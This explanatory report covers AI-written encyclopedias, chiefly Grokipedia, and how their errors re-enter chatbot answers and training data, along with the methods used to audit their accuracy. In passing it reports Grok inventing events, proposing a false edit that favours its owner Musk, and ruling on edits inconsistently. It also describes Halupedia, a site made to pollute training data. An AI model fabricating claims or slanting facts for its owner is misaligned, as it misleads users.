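# Machine-written reference works and their return into AI training data

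## What machine-written reference works are and how they reach later models

Machine-written reference works are encyclopedias and knowledge bases written by language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Other AI systems draw on these works. A chatbot may look up an entry while answering a question, and a developer may include the entry in the text used to train the next model. Either way, a mistake in the entry can reappear in the answers of a model that didn't write it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, expect AI-generated reference systems to become a significant part of the infrastructure of public knowledge.

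One of Grokipedia's two articles about Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, falsely states that he briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970. Grok, the model that writes Grokipedia, had merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, as Adair explained in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). The British historian Richard Evans also found several false statements in his Grokipedia entry. When the Guardian later questioned GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, its answer about Evans cited Grokipedia and repeated claims that had already been discredited, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*.

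The Guardian's test of just over a dozen queries produced nine citations of Grokipedia. The test was small and the journalists picked the questions, so the count can't be used to estimate a general rate. The subjects are more informative. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on Iran's political institutions, the ownership of certain foundations, and Evans, but not on the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the attack on the US Capitol, which thousands of other pages cover. In one answer, it made stronger allegations about the Iranian state's links to the telecom operator MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia does.

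### What kind of source an encyclopedia is

An encyclopedia summarises other sources, so everything in a sound entry can be found in the works it cites. Readers save time by relying on the summary, on the understanding that someone could check it against those works. Wikipedia makes the means of checking public. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) identifies citations, edit histories and governance rules as ways for readers to follow how an entry changes.

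Most readers probably never check the cited sources. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* claims, without giving a figure, that only a few chatbot users look at the sources behind an answer. An error that one click would expose can therefore remain in an entry. Tuquero (2025), reviewing Grokipedia for PolitiFact, found one in the article on the Canadian singer Feist. Grok had copied the Wikipedia text and added that Feist's father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs.

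Other errors take an expert to spot. *Don't Trust Grokipedia!!*, a post on a website about the missionary David Crockett Graham, criticises the Grokipedia entry on him, which credits a digitisation project to a nonexistent "Professor Christopher Crutcher". The post's author, who has studied Graham's life for fifteen years, admits that they might miss a similar error on an unfamiliar subject. Smooth prose makes such errors easier to miss. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* found that fluent model-written text can raise readers' confidence in its accuracy even when it gives them nothing to check it against.

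Models rely on encyclopedias for much the same reasons that people do. Each page covers one subject in declarative sentences and links to related pages. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy all of it. In Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman says that virtually all large language models depend heavily on Wikipedia for training data, though he makes the point in passing and gives no measurements. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, calls Wikipedia the backbone of the internet's "knowledge layer" and argues that whoever sets its rules on sources also shapes the search results and chatbots that draw on it. An encyclopedia is also useful to a chatbot that searches the web because it has a page on nearly everything. When somebody asks about a minor Iranian foundation, the encyclopedia's page may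 be one of the few in English that answer the question directly.

### Pretraining, tokens and retrieval

A language model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of words, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The error is 4.6 if the probability was 1%, and 0.7 if it was 50%.

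A model's training error depends on how well it predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If the training text has Adair managing the White Sox in 1970, the error falls as the model gets better at completing that sentence with "White Sox". One page has very little effect on the total error. Grokipedia's article on Adair the journalist is 5,600 words long, or about 7,500 tokens, which is less than a billionth of a training set of ten trillion tokens. But for an obscure person or place, one long article could be a fair share of the training text on that subject.

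Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without looking anything up. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) turned this knowledge into an encyclopedia by having models from three families write roughly 1.3 million articles from memory. Where the weights hold nothing useful, a model can still produce a plausible-sounding continuation. A made-up statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

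Retrieval means looking up documents while answering or writing. Most chatbots now combine it with parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that build an answer from search results and this stored knowledge, so one paragraph may mix claims from a web page with claims from the weights without showing which are which.

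Synthetic data is model-written text that developers use to train the same model or another one. Laboratories deliberately produce a good deal of it. A Grokipedia article also becomes synthetic data once it enters a training set, even if the developers did not notice that a machine wrote it.

### Two routes back into AI

In a Lawfare discussion in August 2026, DiResta asked whether this kind of text is "entering into training data or search engine data". The difference matters because the two routes work at different speeds and one is much easier to reverse.

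On the retrieval route, the chatbot turns a user's question into search queries, copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's input, and has the model write an answer from them. The model's weights don't change. An entry can affect answers from the time a search engine lists it until someone corrects it or the search engine drops it. Both have happened to Grokipedia. In early February 2026, search analysts reported that it had fallen sharply in Google's ordinary results and AI-written answers. In *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, Savage (2026) describes how he got Grok to delete invented events from an article about him. Grok's explanation for the deletion relied partly on a post on Savage's own website denying the events.

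Companies can also filter what their chatbots retrieve. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, OpenAI told the Guardian that GPT-5.2 searches a broad range of public sources and applies filters against links associated with "high-severity harms". Such a filter would be unlikely to block a page about an invented baseball career.

Chatbots usually link to the pages they retrieve, so analysts can count how often they cite a source. The marketing-data firm Ahrefs found references to Grokipedia in about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft Copilot and two from Perplexity, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*. Established reference works were still cited far more often.

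Such counts are a rough guide to influence. In the data behind *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ChatGPT's searches returned about 1.2 million page addresses, and its answers cited 13.3% of them. For Grok the share was 1.8%. Some of the uncited pages may also have influenced the answers, though many surely contributed nothing. A link also does not prove that the claim came from the linked page. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points to growing evidence that citations in AI-written text routinely fail to support the claims beside them.

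The training route is slower. Developers collect text, filter it, train a model on it, test the model and release it, which takes months. By then, the entry may have changed since it was collected. A team of researchers downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia between 28 and 30 October 2025, within days of the launch, and released the full collection with their paper, *What did Elon change?* (2025). Any developer who trains on that collection gets the entries as they stood in that first week. DiResta waited about two weeks for Grok to correct a false claim about her, so corrections like hers came too late to be included.

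Once a claim is in a model's weights, there is no single line to delete. Developers can retrain the model without the offending text, which is expensive, or train it further to suppress the answer. Methods for editing individual facts are much less reliable than correcting a web page. The model may also repeat the claim without a link, leaving the user no source to check. Model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when models train over several generations on model output, can happen only through training. Tom's Hardware rightly distinguishes citing AI-written text from training on it, though headlines about chatbots quoting Grokipedia often conflate the two.

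### From bots to Grokipedia

Machines wrote encyclopedia articles long before language models could. In Wikipedia's early years, volunteers began to write bots, simple programs that insert values from a database, such as a census table, into a fixed sentence like "[Town] is in [county] and has [number] inhabitants." Some of Wikipedia's language editions consist largely of such articles. A bot's mistakes come from the table or the template, so whoever finds the cause can repair thousands of articles at once. A language model composes each sentence anew, so its mistakes rarely have one cause that anyone can fix.

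Encyclopedias with a political purpose are older still. Zuckerman's essay in Prospect cites Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, which began to appear in 1751. Louis XV suspended it a year later for "destroying royal authority", although mainstream theologians wrote many of its articles. The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, from 1926, had the declared task of showing the superiority of socialist culture. Conservapedia, a conservative American alternative to Wikipedia, followed in 2006.

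Two more recent examples are forks, which are altered copies of an existing encyclopedia. Wikipedia's licence allows them. Ruwiki (2023) adapts the Russian Wikipedia to suit the Russian government's policies, and also draws on the successor to the Soviet encyclopedia. Qiuwen Baike (2023) adapts the Chinese Wikipedia to suit the Chinese government's policies. People wrote or adapted all of these works, and the number of people available limited how much they could rewrite.

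Grokipedia, which launched on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, is largely free of that limit. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". A day after the launch, he predicted that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". DiResta argues that it replaces deliberation with automation and leaves people who spot an error pleading with a bot. Zuckerman objects that it blurs many voices into a single opaque one, and that Musk decides what counts as neutral.

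Not every machine-written reference work aims to be accurate. Two developers started Halupedia in 2026 as a way to pollute AI training data. All of its articles are hallucinations, each invented by a model when a visitor first clicks on the title.

### The stages of the loop

A claim that travels all the way round passes through six stages.

1. Writing. A model drafts an entry from its parametric knowledge, from pages it retrieves or from an older encyclopedia. On Grokipedia, Grok also assembles the citations, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes. Grok itself probably learned from Wikipedia, as LSE Impact Blog's *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (2025) observes, so the first draft already has some machine-digested encyclopedia in it.
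2. Error. The model invents a detail, confuses two people or trusts a bad source. Evans found that the entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repeated Speer's own lies, which a biography had corrected in 2017, according to EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move*.
3. Citation. A chatbot, a website or a journalist repeats the claim and points to the entry. The claim now has a source.
4. Collection. Automated crawlers copy the entry, and the pages that repeat it, into the stores of web text from which developers select training data.
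5. Training. A new model learns from the selected text.
6. Writing again. The new model writes entries of its own, and the claim may be among them. One full round, from a model's training to the use of its text in training the next, is a generation.

A claim can drop out at any stage. An editor may delete it, a filter may discard the page it appears on, or the training text may contain the correct version many times. Outsiders can observe the first three stages on the public web. Collection and training mostly happen inside companies, so evidence about them comes largely from experiments on smaller models and from the few developers who publish their data.

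Musk has described this whole loop as a plan for Grok. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) quotes his post of 20 June 2025, which said that a coming version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". It would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* also reported. His reason was that models trained on uncorrected data take in "far too much garbage". Because xAI would run every step, the rewritten text could reach later models without a search engine or an outside crawler. Whether this would improve Grok depends on whether each rewrite removes more errors than it adds.

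## How AI encyclopedias and knowledge bases are written and revised

Developers have used language models to produce reference works in four ways: rewriting an existing encyclopedia, writing from what the model learned in training, writing from documents the model retrieves, and translating entries from another language. Real systems mix these methods. Grokipedia, for instance, mostly rewrites Wikipedia but also searches the web. The method affects which kinds of mistakes entries contain and how easily readers can trace them to their source.

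### Rewriting Wikipedia: Grokipedia

xAI has not published the instructions that Grok follows, so most of what outsiders know comes from Musk's remarks and from comparing the finished entries with Wikipedia. Musk said that programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair reports. On a podcast that Tuquero quotes, he described the job as researching whatever is publicly available on the internet, fixing Wikipedia's mistakes and adding "a lot more context". Some published entries contained the stray words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which look like a leftover from Grok's working.

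*What did Elon change?*, by Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, compares the first release with Wikipedia as of 28 October 2025. The researchers obtained 883,858 entries and matched them to Wikipedia articles by title. The first release was about 12% as large as English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles drew 4.9 billion human page views that month, roughly 69% of the site's total. xAI seems to have picked subjects mainly by readership, as Musk's description implies.

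About 56% of the entries ended with a notice that the content came from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone who reuses text under that licence must credit Wikipedia and keep the same licence. These entries also had a public log of Grok's changes to the Wikipedia text. The other entries had neither, and xAI's terms of November 2025 treated them like any other output of the Grok chatbot. Most articles now carry the X Community License, which permits non-commercial and research use, as well as commercial use within xAI's acceptable-use rules.

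To measure how far Grok had changed the text, the researchers had to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs of articles automatically. They cut each article into chunks of 250 tokens, each overlapping the one before by 100 tokens, so a 1,000-token article yields six chunks. A small Google model called EmbeddingGemma then turned every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the passage in a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The similarity of two chunks is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, a and b:

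cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, while |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists when drawn as arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. The researchers compared each Wikipedia chunk with every chunk of the matching Grokipedia entry, kept the best match, and averaged the scores over the article.

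Entries with the Wikipedia notice had an average similarity score of 0.90, and the others averaged 0.77. These scores are not percentages of copied words. Two people writing independently about the same power station could still score well above zero. An entry can also score high despite an important change. The unsupported sentence about the death of Feist's father was a single addition to a copied article and would barely have moved its average. Because the matching starts from Wikipedia's chunks, material that Grok added elsewhere may not lower the score at all, and Grok added a great deal. About 96% of entries had at least as many chunks as their Wikipedia counterparts, and the median entry without the notice was about 4.6 times as long, judged by its outline of headings.

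The similarity scores of entries without the notice fall into two clusters, one much closer to Wikipedia than the other. Some of these entries are partly or wholly copied. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal reproduced the opening of Wikipedia's article word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996", without crediting Wikipedia. Across the collection, similarity to Wikipedia was highest in the introductions and fell steadily down the page.

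In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Grok had concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's highest-quality articles, with a bias towards biographies, politics, society and history. This is an odd choice if the aim is to remove errors, because those articles probably have fewer to fix, so a heavy rewrite has more chance of adding some.

All these measurements describe the site in its first week. Version 0.2 followed on 21 November 2025. Grokipedia had more than 5.6 million articles by early 2026 and over six million by August, so most of today's entries did not exist when the researchers copied the site.

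### Writing from memory: GPTKB and LLMpedia

A developer can also have a model write down what it already knows. GPTKB, which Hu and colleagues described in 2025, stores this knowledge as triples, facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, born in, Everett, Massachusetts". The model lists triples about one subject, then does the same for the things named in them. According to *LLMPEDIA*, GPTKB grew to 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. Programs can search triples easily, but people who use chatbots read prose, so *LLMPEDIA* had models write whole articles instead.

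LLMpedia's general run starts from the American engineer Vannevar Bush, the same subject GPTKB started from. It expands breadth-first, covering every subject one link away from Bush before those two links away. For each subject, the model proposes six or seven section headings, then writes the article under them in Wikipedia's markup, turning the names of other possible subjects into links. The program collects the links, filters them, and adds the remaining ones to a queue of subjects.

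The filters work in three stages. Normalisation removes capitalisation and punctuation, so that "U.S." and "US" count as one name. The model then judges whether each remaining name deserves an article, rejecting "Engineer" but accepting the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. Finally, the program compares each candidate's embedding with those of existing subjects. If the similarity score is above 0.90, a model reads about thirty words from the opening of each article and decides whether both describe the same thing. This merges "Oxford University" with "University of Oxford" but keeps Apple the company separate from the fruit.

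The largest run used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which wrote 1,008,947 articles. Its links thinned out as follows.

| Point in the process | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Links in the articles | 70,165,356 |
| Candidates after a first consolidation | 12,479,792 |
| Distinct names after normalisation | 2,293,089 |
| Names the model judged worth an article | 1,654,284 |
| Subjects left after the embedding check | 1,120,843 |
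| New subjects added to the queue | 1,063,929 |

Only 1.5% of the links led to a new subject, mainly because most of them repeated names that other articles had already mentioned. Nearly half of the 2.3 million distinct names passed the filters and reached the queue. In smaller runs of about 120,000 articles each, the share of links that led to a new subject was higher, at 6.1% for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.1% for Llama 3.3, because there were fewer existing subjects to duplicate.

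The filters still fail on identically spelled names. Two places both written as "Dresden" can become one subject, and GPTKB had persistent trouble of the same kind. Grokipedia similarly merged two men named Bill Adair even though it can search the web, so retrieval evidently doesn't prevent such mistakes.

The model's choice of links also determines what the encyclopedia covers. The three model families started from the same subject, but the sets of subjects they went on to cover overlapped by only 7.3%. About 43% of the subjects in LLMpedia had no Wikipedia article. Some of those may be real gaps in Wikipedia, but an article written from a model's memory has no source documents, so a reader who wants evidence has to find it elsewhere.

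The researchers also tried having the model first draft a fact sheet with a confidence score for each fact and link. This raised costs by about a third but improved precision, the share of correct claims among those the evidence could confirm or refute, by only 1.6 percentage points, so they left it out of the large runs. They have published every prompt and article, which makes LLMpedia far easier to audit than Grokipedia.

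LLMpedia also helps judge how close Grokipedia is to Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi compared the words in paired Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles, giving more weight to rare ones, and found a similarity of 0.46 to 0.49. LLMpedia's articles scored 0.256. Its models were almost certainly trained on Wikipedia but did not have access to its text while writing. *LLMPEDIA* attributes Grokipedia's higher score to Grok repackaging retrieved text, which fits Musk's own account.

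### Writing from retrieved documents: STORM

The knowledge stored in a model's parameters covers obscure subjects poorly and stops at the date when the training text was collected. STORM, a research system that Shao and colleagues at Stanford presented in 2024, gathers sources before it writes. It first examines Wikipedia articles on related subjects to find the perspectives that a good article should cover. One copy of the model then asks questions as a writer with one of these perspectives, and another copy answers them from web pages. STORM turns these exchanges into an outline and writes each section with citations to the pages it found. Its developers worked with about a hundred articles, compared with a million for LLMpedia.

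Retrieval gives readers a page to check for each claim, though the page may be wrong or the model may misread it. It also limits the encyclopedia to what is online. In *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, McGrady (2025) observes that Grok can find text on the web faster than Wikipedia's editors can, but questions whether it has access to books and articles that aren't there. LLMpedia doesn't use retrieval because it mixes claims from web pages with claims from the model's weights.

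Chatbot companies have since turned the method into a product. Google launched a "deep research" feature in December 2024, and OpenAI launched one in February 2025. These features run many searches and then write a long report with citations on the user's topic. Unlike an encyclopedia entry, the report stays private unless someone publishes it.

### Machine translation: BaiduWiki

The Chinese search company Baidu has run the encyclopedia Baidu Baike, which had 30 million articles by 2025, since 2006. On 30 January 2026, Baidu launched BaiduWiki, an international version in English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. AI tools, including Baidu's ERNIE model, translated selected articles from the Chinese. BaiduWiki had passed one million articles by 1 February. Baidu presents it as a guide to Chinese culture for foreign readers and a competitor to Wikipedia. Registered users can edit the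 pages.

Translation leaves a model less room to invent content than the other methods do, because the original determines what the article should contain. But it also carries over the original's errors and omissions. Baidu Baike has to comply with Chinese censorship, so its omissions on political subjects can now reach readers in five more languages. Readers who find the same claim in the English and Spanish versions may think one confirms the other, even though both are translations of the same Chinese article.

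### How Grok reviews changes

Readers can suggest changes to a Grokipedia entry but cannot edit it directly. A logged-in reader highlights a passage, describes the change in a form and supplies sources, and Grok reviews the suggestion. The entry's public log lists the suggestion as "in review", then as "approved" or "rejected", and as "implemented" once Grok has changed the text. In the months after the launch, the median time to a decision was about three minutes, according to figures that DiResta and Robertson cite.

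Whether Grokipedia makes a correction can depend heavily on the wording of the request, as the journalist Charlie Savage learned from the entry about him. A pseudonymous Wikipedia editor, who had already sent Grokipedia more than a hundred suggestions, asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the entry's errors and make the necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request as too vague and objected that the post was self-published by someone with a motive to counter criticism. Savage thought the policy reasonable in general, but independent sources would have had no reason to deny an event that Grok had made up.

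The editor then tried to correct a single passage, which said that a writer for *National Review* had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. The editor added a Justice Department press release, which helped to show that the agreement did not exist until 19 August. Grok correctly deleted the passage, and described the same blog post as reliable because Savage was writing about his own work. It had treated the post in the opposite way in its earlier review of the entry.

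Grok also proposes changes itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis of the site's edits from October 2025 to January 2026 by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. They seemed to follow trending topics and daily news on X, Musk's social network. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

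Grok's rejections can look like editorial judgement. When the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned down an interview with a Fox News host, Grok proposed adding the episode to her entry, then rejected the idea as a "minor interpersonal conflict". But the same model proposes and checks changes, so both steps can share the same mistake. On 31 January 2026, the day after a new batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein came out, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times. A reviewer with the same outdated information would have had no reason to object.

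### The halt of April 2026

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a simple fact, that SpaceX had recently gone public. Their suggestion stayed in review, as did other readers' requests for the same change.

They then built a much larger sample. Grokipedia's search box suggests the most-viewed entries whose titles contain a given word, and entering the 10,000 most common title words gave them more than 300,000 pages. They analysed 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit, which had 225,496 suggestions in total. Two automated editors, "grok" and "Grok Editor", made 57.8% of them. This is lower than the Tow Center's figure, probably in part because the new sample covers months in which the automated editors had stopped. Thirteen people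 made 42.6% of the human suggestions, nearly 40,000 edits, and the busiest submitted over 8,000 corrections.

Grok made almost no decisions on edits after 25 April. On the ChatGPT entry, it had approved twelve edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, and every later edit was still waiting. Grok might have kept changing articles without updating the queue, so DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 25 April. They found no changes to the body text of any page.

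By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still sending about 216 a week, or about 3,000 since the halt, so most of the backlog seems to have built up earlier. Spam probably doesn't explain the backlog, because the site had tagged 97% of submissions as factual updates, and Grok had approved or implemented 76.5% of these before the halt. The automated editors had stopped submitting, in stages, between March and mid-April, before the review queue froze. DiResta and Robertson could not tell whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

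The log had become unreliable even before the halt. On 14 March, Grok appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once. The site ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted, and the rewrite removed many of those passages. Earlier approvals then appeared in the log as rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive shows ten edits from launch week to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. The site's log now shows nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to contain the changes. Outsiders could spot this only because the Tow Center had kept a copy of the log. The public feed it had collected the edits from stopped working between mid-January and early March.

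Updates resumed in late September 2026. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again rechecking some entries and processing readers' suggestions. Version 0.3 came out the same day with a new logo and a redesigned home page and live edits page, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), which names the company behind the site as SpaceXAI, xAI's new name. But when Adair described the site on 2 November, its articles were often out of date, and the entry that credits him with another man's baseball career was still online.

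### What Wikipedia's public record adds

Wikipedia keeps the past versions of each page, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one. Researchers studying Ruwiki, the Russian fork of Wikipedia, could therefore work from its editing records. Grokipedia runs on different software, and *What did Elon change?* had to use embeddings because no such history was available. Grokipedia's log of suggestions is a poor substitute because it records rulings on requests, and the March rewrite showed that those rulings can later change.

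People also argue about Wikipedia articles in public. DiResta points out that on Wikipedia, unlike on Grokipedia, she can argue with human editors on an article's discussion page, offer evidence and appeal.

Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, has no special editorial powers and has to make his case to the other editors. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, recounts how Wales called in November 2025 for a more neutral approach to the article titled "Gaza genocide". Other editors objected on the discussion page, where readers can still find the exchange, and one told him to show his evidence, adding that he was "just an editor". McGrady notes that Wikipedia, unlike nearly all earlier encyclopedias, needs nobody's permission to publish.

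Wikipedia's openness takes up a lot of its volunteers' time. Editors had spent long hours weighing evidence for the Gaza article before Wales stepped in, which is partly why his proposal angered them. McGrady cites a 2019 study that found articles with many such disputes tended to be of higher quality. But contested subjects also attract more editors, so the disputes may not be the cause.

### The case for AI-assisted encyclopedias

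Several of Grokipedia's critics think AI could still help write a good encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson find many Grokipedia articles thorough and well structured. They expect that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover notable people and events more broadly and in more depth, particularly if people check the work.

Adair bases his argument on the two articles about his career. Wikipedia's is 700 words long and has no errors, but it dwells on trivial events, plays down larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy keeps him from improving it. Grokipedia's is eight times as long, repetitive and full of mistakes, but Grok found details on obscure web pages that Wikipedia's volunteers had missed. Adair thinks future volunteers could use AI to find such details. The model would suggest material, and people would decide what to publish. On Grokipedia,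 the model makes that decision, though people can suggest changes.

Sometimes a rewrite is easier to read than the original. Wikipedia's article on the Canadian actress Ellen David covered her career in one sentence that listed her films. Grok replaced that sentence with a short summary and a table of roles. *What did Elon change?* counts this as an improvement.

Wikipedia's editors have so far been reluctant to try much of this. They accepted simple bots under careful control, but many see language models as contrary to the whole purpose of their work, according to LSE Impact Blog. McGrady mostly approves of their caution, though he suspects they are missing some chances to save labour. He finds Grokipedia's use of primary and self-published sources, which Wikipedia restricts, the most instructive experiment. Few people write about journalists, for example, so an encyclopedia could have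 fuller and more current articles about them if it drew on their own writing. Using such sources would also give companies and politicians more influence over the articles about themselves.

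## How accurate they are

An encyclopedia of six million entries is too large to check by hand, so researchers have used language models to check a few claims from each of many articles. These audits produce error rates but leave many claims undecided. Journalists and specialists have also read single entries closely. They can settle more of the claims they check, but they mostly choose entries about themselves or their own field, so their counts don't give an error rate for a whole encyclopedia.

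### How a claim-level audit works

Audits of long model-written texts commonly follow a method that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 with FActScore, which breaks a text into single claims and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. FActScore counts a claim as unsupported if Wikipedia either contradicts it or doesn't mention it. VeriScore, from 2024, labels these two cases separately, as does the three-step audit in *LLMPEDIA*.

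1. Extraction. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, acts as the judge and picks up to ten claims from the article. Each claim has to name the subject, state one fact and contain no opinion or hedging.
2. Retrieval. A program looks for evidence using only the subject's name. It doesn't search for the article's own wording, so a false claim can't steer it towards pages that repeat the claim. The evidence is either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three pages from vetted websites, such as Britannica, government archives, journals and news agencies.
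3. Verdict. The judge compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, refuted or insufficient. "Insufficient" means that the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

If an article has N claims, of which S are supported, R are refuted and U are undecided, the measures are:

- precision = S / (S + R)
- true rate = S / N
- false rate = R / N
- unverifiable rate = U / N

Suppose a model writes about a small railway bridge, and the judge extracts ten claims. Wikipedia's article on the bridge confirms five of them: the river, the nearest town, the opening year, the length and the building material. The article names a different engineer, so the judge marks that claim as refuted. It doesn't mention the cost, the contractor, the number of workers or a flood in 1931, so those four claims stay undecided. Precision is 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. The true rate is 5/10, or 50%, the false rate is 10%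 and the unverifiable rate is 40%.

Precision looks high because it leaves out the four undecided claims. If Wikipedia's article hadn't mentioned an engineer, precision would have been 5/5, or 100%, even though the model's article would be no better. The true rate would still have been 50%, but it counts every undecided claim as wrong. If all four are right, nine of the ten claims are true.

*LLMPEDIA* calculates these measures for each article and averages them across articles, so long and short articles count equally.

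### Results for LLMpedia

When GPT-5-mini wrote from memory about subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge rated 68.4% of its claims true, 30.5% unverifiable and 1.2% false. If those verdicts are right, between about 68% and 99% of the claims are correct, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true.

Wikipedia had articles on only 56.7% of the subjects. For the others, the researchers checked claims against the vetted websites and found that 57.6% were true. This figure excludes subjects for which the search found no usable evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, these were 94 of the 386 sampled subjects missing from Wikipedia. They are presumably among the most obscure, so the model may well have done worse on them.

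*LLMPEDIA* contrasts the 68.4% with GPT-5-mini's MMLU score, which is more than 21 points higher. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because every exam question has a known correct answer, whereas the audit gives no credit for a correct statement that Wikipedia omits. Still, an exam tests only what its designers thought to ask, while an encyclopedia writer has to choose which facts to include.

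The same paper also contains a much better result for GPT-5-mini, a true rate of 89.5% in a test of 500 articles that the researchers used to choose their settings. The difference seems to come mostly from the subjects. The 500 articles came from a run of only 5,000, and LLMpedia covers subjects in order of their distance from its starting point, Vannevar Bush, so a short run stays close to him, among well-known people and institutions. In the largest run, 2,403 subjects were within two links of Bush, 40,923 were exactly three links away, and about 96% of all subjects were more than three links away. A run of 5,000 articles that grew at the same pace would therefore stop partway through the subjects three links out.

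The unverifiable rate rose from 4% for subjects one link from Bush to 43% for those six links away, while precision fell only from 97.9% to 96.5% and the false rate stayed below 2%. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the evidence gets thinner with distance from Bush and that the model doesn't hallucinate more. The figures don't establish the second part, because thin evidence also makes hallucinations harder to refute. If the model invented more details about distant subjects, those details could be counted as unverifiable instead of false.

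### How much depends on the audit

The earlier version of the paper used the same judge model on a smaller run of 741,000 articles and reported different rates. On subjects covered by Wikipedia, the judge rated 74.7% of claims true, 15.5% unverifiable and 9.8% false. The larger run reached more obscure subjects, which could account for some of the change. But the false rate also fell from 8.4% to 0.8% for LLMpedia articles on a set of 1,000 famous subjects, so the researchers probably changed how readily the judge calls a claim false.

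The earlier figures support the explanation for the small test's true rate of 89.5%. They are fairly close to it, at 88.2% two links from Bush and 84.2% three links away. The small test's false rate of 4.5% was also higher than the rate at any distance in the newer audit, so its figures probably belong with the older ones. The difference between 89.5% and 68.4% therefore reflects both a change of subjects and what looks like a change of method.

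To check the judge, the researchers showed a person 129 claims, each with the evidence and the judge's verdict, and asked whether the verdict was right. They had picked 99 claims checked against Wikipedia, 33 with each label, and 30 checked against web pages, ten with each label. The person agreed with 87.9% to 93.9% of the supported and insufficient verdicts. The person's corrections partly cancelled out, so the number of supported claims rose only from 33 to 37 in the Wikipedia group and from ten to 13 in the web group.

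The judge did worse on refuted claims. In the larger group it counted 33 and the person counted only 24, so at least nine of the judge's refutations were wrong. At least three of its ten refutations in the smaller group were also wrong. These mistakes hardly affect the true rate, but they make the false rate and precision less reliable. The person also saw the judge's label before deciding, which may have encouraged agreement. The person checked only whether the verdict followed from the evidence, so they could approve a wrong verdict if the Wikipedia article was mistaken.

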